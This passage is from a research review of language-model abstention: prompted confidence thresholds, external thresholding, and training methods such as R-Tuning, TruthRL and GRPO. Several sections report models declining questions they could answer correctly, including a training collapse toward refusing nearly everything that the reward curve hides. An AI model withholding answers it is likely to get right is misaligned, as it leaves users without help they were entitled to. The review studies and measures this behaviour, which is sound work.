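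Answering nearly everything can be the right choice in this test. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions and cannot tell which answers are wrong. Its expected score per answer at penalty λ is 0.9 − 0.1λ, which is 0.8 at a penalty of 1 and 0.4 at 5, so it should answer everything. At the two highest penalties, 25 and 100, the thresholds are 0.96 and 0.99 and the expected score is −1.6 and −9.1. The model should answer nothing there, and answering nearly everything is a clear failure.

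Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none, so they change the training. But the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more when the stated threshold rose. Either the questions or the wording of the prompts could explain the difference. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA prompt stated the threshold directly, while Mohamadi and colleagues' prompts stated penalties and left the model to work out the threshold.

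OpenAI's GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple choice with four options. They instructed the model to answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise to output "5" to ask an all-knowing adviser. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

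GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold T rose, but it abstained far too often when T was low. Moon reports that it abstained 47% of the time at a 10% threshold. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that followed the rule with accurate beliefs would never abstain at 10%. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right.

Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to these decisions. Let C be the model's confidence in its chosen option, as a percentage, rescaled on separate questions to match its accuracy. Leaving out a small term for the difficulty of the question, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and abstain when

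T = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

A model that followed the rule would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold T equals its confidence C. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%. The formula puts the switching point below the confidence at every level up to 100%, so GPT-4o was always too cautious. The switch was also gradual, with the fitted chance of abstaining at 80% confidence rising from about 24% when T is 10% to 75% when T is 80%.

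The caution may come partly from the prompt, which offered an adviser who knows every answer and set no penalty for asking. That option is worth more than a bare "I don't know". With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B, Google's open model, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until T reached 80. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. The Gemma result therefore shows that some wording can elicit the behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to an ordinary instruction.

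Moon summarises several other studies, most of which found weak or uneven responses to stated penalties. Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but did not maximise their expected score. The models chose better when the decision came separately from the question, or when the prompts split it into answering, estimating confidence and calculating expected value. Using their RiskEval test, Jiawei Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models abstained at nearly the same rate across stated penalties. Applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence gave better scores.

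In I-CALM, another 2026 study, Haotian Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining affected decisions far more than the penalty for errors did. Some of this asymmetry is rational. If abstaining earns a points, the threshold for answering is (a + λ)/(1 + λ). With a reward of 0 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5. Adding half a point to the reward raises it to 0.75, whereas adding half a point to the penalty raises it only to 0.6.

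### One extra line in the prompt

Moon's experiments vary the threshold and the wording separately. The main ones tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training, on 1,000 short questions. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. Under Kalai and colleagues' wording at a threshold of 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, at −0.23 to −1.08 points per question. When told never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right.

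Moon also used 500 of the questions to test the effect of a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives abstention rates with and without this line. The last four rows are models outside the main group of 12.

| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With the line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
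| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 36% | 37% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 54% | 59% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it. The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule.

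The 93% abstention rate could explain why the threshold had no effect with the line, but not why it had none without the line, where the rate had plenty of room to rise. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B had room even with the line, and their rates rose by only 2.6 and 3.4 points.

Other wording changes also mattered more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, stating the rule as a 3-point penalty produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. A request to keep the reply short lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%. The extra line both names the abstention reply and restricts the format, and Moon cannot separate the two effects. Naming the reply is probably what matters, since the request for a short reply lowered abstention and the permission raised it.

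These results qualify Mohamadi and colleagues' conclusion. A prompt can make models abstain often, at least small ones, but how often they abstain depends much more on whether the prompt offers abstention as a reply than on the penalty it states for a wrong answer.

Small and frontier models seem to differ most in how they respond to the threshold. The frontier models on SimpleQA and GPT-4o on multiple choice abstained more as the threshold rose, even if by the wrong amount, while Moon's small models did not. Size may be part of the reason, since larger models in three of Moon's families responded more when given a probability to compare with the threshold. But greater capability does not guarantee a response, since the 11 frontier models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely responded to penalties.

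### Ignoring the rule and misjudging one's own accuracy

A low score can come from poor confidence estimates or from failure to apply the rule. A model that applies the rule perfectly but estimates a 95% chance of being right when it is right half the time will answer far too often, though it will still decline questions when the threshold rises above its estimate. A model that estimates its accuracy well but doesn't apply the rule will answer the same questions at every threshold, and those answers may be much better than the ones it withholds.

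Moon's first check doesn't require measuring the model's confidence. If a model abstains at a threshold of 0.5, its confidence must be at most 0.5, so answering the same question at 0.9 is inconsistent. Under the rule without the extra line, the 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one version was inconsistent on 40%.

Moon acknowledges that a stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, and that some reversals may be noise. When Moon sampled five replies from OLMo 3 to each of 100 questions, the model made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. Changing a number in the prompt could easily reverse decisions this unstable.

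With the extra line, contradictions were rare and the models almost always abstained. Their stated confidence does not fit the explanation that they believed almost every answer had less than an even chance of being correct. OLMo 3 declined 97% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, yet in a separate exchange it rated its answers at least 90% likely to be correct on 93% of questions. Even under the rule without the line, the models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below, or 3 points less often with a string-matching grader. If a model acted on its stated confidence, the gap would be 100 points.

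Moon then ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate its own chance of being correct. The prompt showed the model its earlier answer, gave a probability that the answer was correct, stated the threshold, and asked it to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. Moon measured how much the choice changed between thresholds in cases like this, then subtracted the change in cases where the rule requires the same action at both thresholds. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

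As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the supplied probability at which OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer and abstain rose from 0.55 to 0.68, about a third as much. For Tulu 3, that probability fell slightly.

The low average somewhat overstates the failure, because a model whose switching points are all correct can still score 0.22 or less if its choices change gradually. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on the model's own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability. The models applied a threshold better when they had no answer of their own to consider. When Moon described the situation abstractly, without the question and answer, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51.

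Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on the test with their own answers, though from only 20 questions. In ordinary use, their abstention rates had barely changed with the threshold. They could partly apply a threshold to a probability they were given, but did not when they had to supply the probability themselves.

The models were fairly good at choosing which questions to answer but very poor at adjusting how many they answered. With the extra line, the 12 versions answered only 7% to 9% of questions. Moon scored the answers the models gave to those questions when told never to abstain, and about 85% were right, compared with 47% over all questions. Picking the same number of questions by P(True), the model's probability that its own answer is correct, gave 87% to 89%, which was not clearly better.

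A model can score well without following the threshold, as OLMo 2 32B did. With the rule alone at a threshold of 0.75, it earned 0.33 points per question more than always abstaining would have, although it abstained at about the same rate at all three thresholds. Adding the line raised abstention to 98% and removed almost all of the gain.

### Putting the threshold back outside the model

Moon's alternative is to instruct the model never to abstain, then have a program decide whether to release its answer. The program converts P(True) into an estimated chance that the answer is right, using a nondecreasing curve fitted to graded answers. It releases the answer if the estimate exceeds t, so raising t never increases the number of answers released.

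The table compares this with the extra line, averaged over the 12 versions. Gains are relative to always abstaining, with a correct answer earning 1 and an abstention earning t.

| Threshold | Line: answered | right | gain | External: answered | right | gain | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 0.025 | 46% | 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 0.008 | 17% | 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
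| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −0.005 | 4% | 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better at 0.5, mainly because it released many more answers. At 0.75 the difference was within the margin of error, and at 0.9 both methods were about as good as always abstaining. Moon estimates that changing the grades of two or three replies per model would erase the differences at the two higher thresholds.

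The comparison also favours the external threshold because Moon fitted the curve to graded answers from the same 500 questions, though never to the answer being decided. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of questions and scored worse than always abstaining, and 0.071 below the prompt with the extra line. This is probably because answers with the same P(True) value are less likely to be right on PopQA's obscure subjects than on trivia. When the curve was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too strict, but it still beat the extra line by 0.104 at 0.5 and did about as well at 0.75.

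Without the conversion, the method scored worse than abstaining on every question. With raw P(True) values and a threshold of 0.75, the average score was 0.650, while abstaining on everything would have earned 0.75. The method also needs enough graded answers. On OLMo 3, at a threshold of 0.75, using a curve fitted to 100 graded answers lost 0.042 points per question on the penalty scale, while using one fitted to 200 gained 0.023.

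## Training experiments on learned abstention

A developer can change Moon's external threshold at any time without changing the language model. Each setting gives one point on the risk-coverage curve, so a single model yields the whole curve. A developer can also train the model itself to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. The trained model then answers a roughly fixed share of questions at a fixed error rate. This gives a single point on the curve, and moving it usually requires retraining.

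### Comparing a point with a curve

Zhang and colleagues give an example of two models that abstain. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Correct minus wrong | 4.9% | 64% |
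| Accuracy among answers | 99% | 90% |

The cautious model does better on two of these scores and worse on the other two. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, the share of wrong answers counts it as a correct answer, and their difference counts it as halfway between the two. Withholding answers at random would also lower the share of wrong answers. No score in the table shows which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second model might also be 99% accurate on the 5% of answers it is most confident in.

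Researchers can compare abstention training fairly with confidence thresholding by matching coverage. If the trained model answers 70% of questions, they keep the 70% of the untrained model's answers with the highest confidence, then compare error rates.

### How the training works

*R-Tuning* (Zhang et al., 2023) uses supervised training. The starting model answers the training questions, and a judge model grades the answers. The starting model then learns to imitate example texts, each of which gives the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At test time, an answer marked "unsure" counts as an abstention.

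These labels set a confidence threshold that nobody chose. Among questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, 60% of the examples end in "I am sure". A model that learned this pattern perfectly and always wrote the more probable ending would write "I am sure" whenever its chance of being right was above one half.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a different version as a baseline, sampling 256 answers to each question and relabelling the question "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping its ordinary label, so the examples teach the model to answer questions it nearly always gets wrong. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in the training, the model declined 91.3% of questions and solved 2.4%, down from 83% before training.

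Wei and colleagues' own method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned more. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The rescaled reward is then +1 for the abstention and −1 for the wrong answer, so the model learns to abstain on such questions. If abstaining also earned −1, both rescaled rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

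With retrieved documents in the prompt, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's share of wrong answers on CRAG, a set of factual questions, from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its share of correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version that gave no credit for abstaining reached 60.3% correct but left 39.5% wrong. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time. Wei and colleagues did not compare the methods at matched coverage, so these figures do not separate better answers from better choices about when to answer.

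Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same rewards, except that a wrong answer loses λ points. They train a separate model for each λ. On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained with λ = 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. On competition mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 lowered wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%.

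At a penalty of 10, the model that always answers would average about −0.25 points per mathematics problem, and the one trained for that penalty would average about +0.35. The mathematics figures may be slightly optimistic because they come from the same validation problems that the researchers used to select each model. Still, the models together roughly trace a risk-coverage curve, with each point requiring its own training run.

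### Answering better or rejecting better

Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of three sets of factual questions, for nine settings in total. They then used their formula for selective risk to separate two possible sources of any advantage, correcting answers that the starting model got wrong and choosing better which questions to decline.

At the same coverage, TruthRL had an average risk of 26.9%, compared with 31.3% for its starting model with a threshold on semantic entropy. Better choice of which questions to decline explains almost none of this gap. The starting model was wrong on 84.29% of the questions that TruthRL declined and on 84.64% of those withheld by the semantic entropy threshold. But TruthRL corrected more errors than it introduced, by a margin equal to 5.07% of the answers it gave.

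Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA is a typical case. TruthRL and semantic entropy both answered 72.7% of questions, with risks of 16.2% and 22.1% respectively. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points relative to semantic entropy, while slightly worse rejections raised it by 0.2.

The split classifies every abstention by the starting model's answer, so it counts a refusal as good even if the model learned the fact during training and did not need to decline.

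If the advantage comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a threshold to decide when the model abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then applying a threshold to semantic entropy or to a probe of the model's hidden states. The table gives average selective risk over the nine settings, with coverage in each row matched to that of the model trained to abstain. UCPO, a 2026 method, replaces TruthRL's fixed reward for abstaining with a credit that changes during training.

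| Trained to abstain with | Risk of that model | Starting model, semantic entropy | Starting model, probe | Trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | Trained for accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

On these questions, training with R-Tuning or UCPO gave worse results than applying a threshold to the starting model without that training. TruthRL was more competitive, but accuracy training with a probe had 1.49 points lower risk on average than three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons.

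That result depends heavily on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering and accounts for nine of the 17 wins. On the other two models, the recipe won only eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also not independent, because the three versions of TruthRL behaved almost identically. The results are best read as a clear win on one model and a tie on the other two. A tie still favors thresholds, because the developer can adjust them afterwards.

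Accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, but a probe refitted after training still ranked them well. Despite the weaker confidence signals, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 matched comparisons with the starting model. All the measured risks are probably somewhat too high, because the judge wrongly failed 25 of 300 hand-checked outputs and wrongly passed only one.

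Zhang and colleagues also added a threshold to TruthRL, using Qwen3-8B. The threshold can only lower coverage, because there is no answer to release when the model has already declined a question. The combination sometimes did better than their own method at low coverage, but it did worse near the coverage TruthRL reaches without a threshold.

### Answer rates that ignore the reward

In theory, raising the reward for abstaining makes a trained model answer fewer questions. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining mean the model should answer only when its chance of being correct exceeds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, respectively. Yet the three versions of TruthRL trained with these rewards answered nearly the same share of questions, averaging 55.4%, 55.8% and 55.4% over nine settings.

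In a separate series of runs on Qwen2.5-7B, coverage stayed nearly full when the reward for abstaining was −1, dropped abruptly at −0.9, and changed little as the reward increased further.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. Suppose a wrong answer earns −1, and a group of five responses contains three abstentions and two wrong answers. After the division, each abstention gets +0.82 and each wrong answer −1.22, whether abstaining earns −0.9 or 0, because the division cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. If abstaining also earns exactly −1, there is no gap, so nothing pushes the model to abstain. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

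Mohamadi and colleagues trained their puzzle models with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why their penalties did change coverage. Wei and colleagues, however, found that the same three rewards raised abstention from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. Their models were given retrieved documents, and groups of sampled answers with mixed outcomes may be more common in that setting.

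### Collapse to refusing everything

Zhang and colleagues connect the narrow answer rates to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns a more extreme failure in which training drives a model towards answering nothing.

Let p be the probability that the model attempts an answer, and m the average score it earns when it does. Training adjusts a number v that determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting value v₀. Each step then pushes v by an amount proportional to

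p(1 − p) × (m − β(v − v₀)).

If many training questions are so hard that answering everything would lose points on average, v falls. It also falls for questions the model would usually answer correctly, because the questions share most of the model's parameters. Once p, the probability of answering, is down to 0.001, the factor p(1 − p) is also about 0.001. This factor multiplies both the reward for answering easy questions and the pull back towards the starting model, so both almost vanish. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. If every question had its own v, training would converge on Chow's rule instead.

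Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 held-out questions from the part of the mixture that it answers well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps, in a single run.

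Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiments fit this account. With an error penalty of λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At both penalties, a model that answered every puzzle and got 15% wrong would lose points on average. Che and colleagues see no conflict with TruthRL's success, because its penalty is only 1 and answering all of its training questions may not lose points on average.

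Their repair also moves the threshold outside the model. The model always answers and reports a confidence c, and its reward is

2 × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term for correctness is essential. Without it, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.79 by reporting 0.3, but it could raise this to 0.91 by giving worse answers that are right 10% of the time and reporting 0.1. With the term, the same change lowers the average from 1.39 to 1.11. On the small model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage after thresholding from 47% to about 80%. A separate classifier read the confidence from the model's hidden state, so these runs do not test confidence that a model states in words.

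### Training a selector or training the model

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also favours a separate component. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with four variants of reinforcement learning, three runs each, and separately trained a selector to judge the unchanged model's answers. They tested all the systems at confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which they had used in the reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer scored minus the threshold, and an abstention scored 0.

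| System, on TriviaQA | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model with the threshold in its prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best of the four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Filter on recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain more, but the differences between variants changed sign from run to run, and no variant clearly helped. One reason may be that if none of the sampled responses is an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average reward cancels the change. The selector took 1.9 hours to train, compared with 23.7 hours for reinforcement learning.

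The filter and the selector judged identical answers, so the selector's gain comes entirely from rejecting better. At the threshold of 0.65, the filter answered 40% of questions with an error rate of 23.0%, while the selector answered 41% with an error rate of 16.2%. But P(True) is a fairly weak baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TruthRL also rejected better than a threshold on P(True). The starting model had wrongly answered 84% of the questions TruthRL declined, compared with 75% of those withheld by P(True). TruthRL had no such advantage over semantic entropy, which the Qwen3-14B study did not test.

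The selector scored −0.012 on NQ-Open, below the zero for always abstaining. Exact-match grading understated this score. In a partial review of 150 responses, one person with AI assistance found that 40 responses marked wrong by exact match were correct. Correcting those grades raised the score to −0.004, still below zero.

### Training on stated thresholds

A single trained model could recover the whole curve if it learned to follow a threshold in its prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on prompts with varying penalties. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it did not match models that were each trained for a single penalty.

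Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 TriviaQA questions whose prompts stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The training target was to answer if a recalibrated P(True) exceeded the threshold and to abstain otherwise. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and none at 0.9.

Training on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) worked better. Coverage fell steadily, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. At 0.4 and 0.6, which it had not seen in training, the model scored higher than it would have by always abstaining. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance. To pass, its decisions at unseen thresholds had to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one, and they never did. Moon ran this version only once.

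The learned abstention was also fragile. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised the two-threshold model's coverage at the 0.75 threshold from 1% to more than 90%, and the four-threshold model failed in the same way. It was unclear whether the two-threshold model had learned about its own knowledge, because a control trained on another model's labels chose questions about equally well. The two-threshold model had probably learned which questions are hard in general. An external threshold on the original model scored higher at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75. In a more encouraging single run on Qwen2.5-7B, training raised the score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088.

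### Beyond short answers

Matched coverage lets researchers compare the risk of a model that declines in its own words with that of a classifier with a reject option. This keeps the risk-coverage framing usable, but only when each response can be clearly graded as correct, wrong or abstained. Nearly all of these experiments use short factual questions. The exceptions use logic puzzles, mathematics or medical exam questions, which also have answers that a grader can check against a key.

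Even some short answers don't fit neatly into the three verdicts of correct, wrong and abstention. Zhang and colleagues' grading instructions include a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The reply "Malia" counts as wrong, while a reply that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other daughter counts as an abstention. Under TruthRL's rewards, a model that knows only one name would sensibly learn to add the admission. Measured coverage would then fall, even though the user would still learn one of the names.

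The split into answering and rejecting compares what happened to the same question before and after training, which doesn't work for a biography. The starting model might make 50 claims about a person and the trained model 30, many of them about different events. The trained model has answered the question, so its coverage is 100%. Most of the claims it left out have no counterpart in the new biography, so the comparison can't show whether it withheld an error or wrote about something else.
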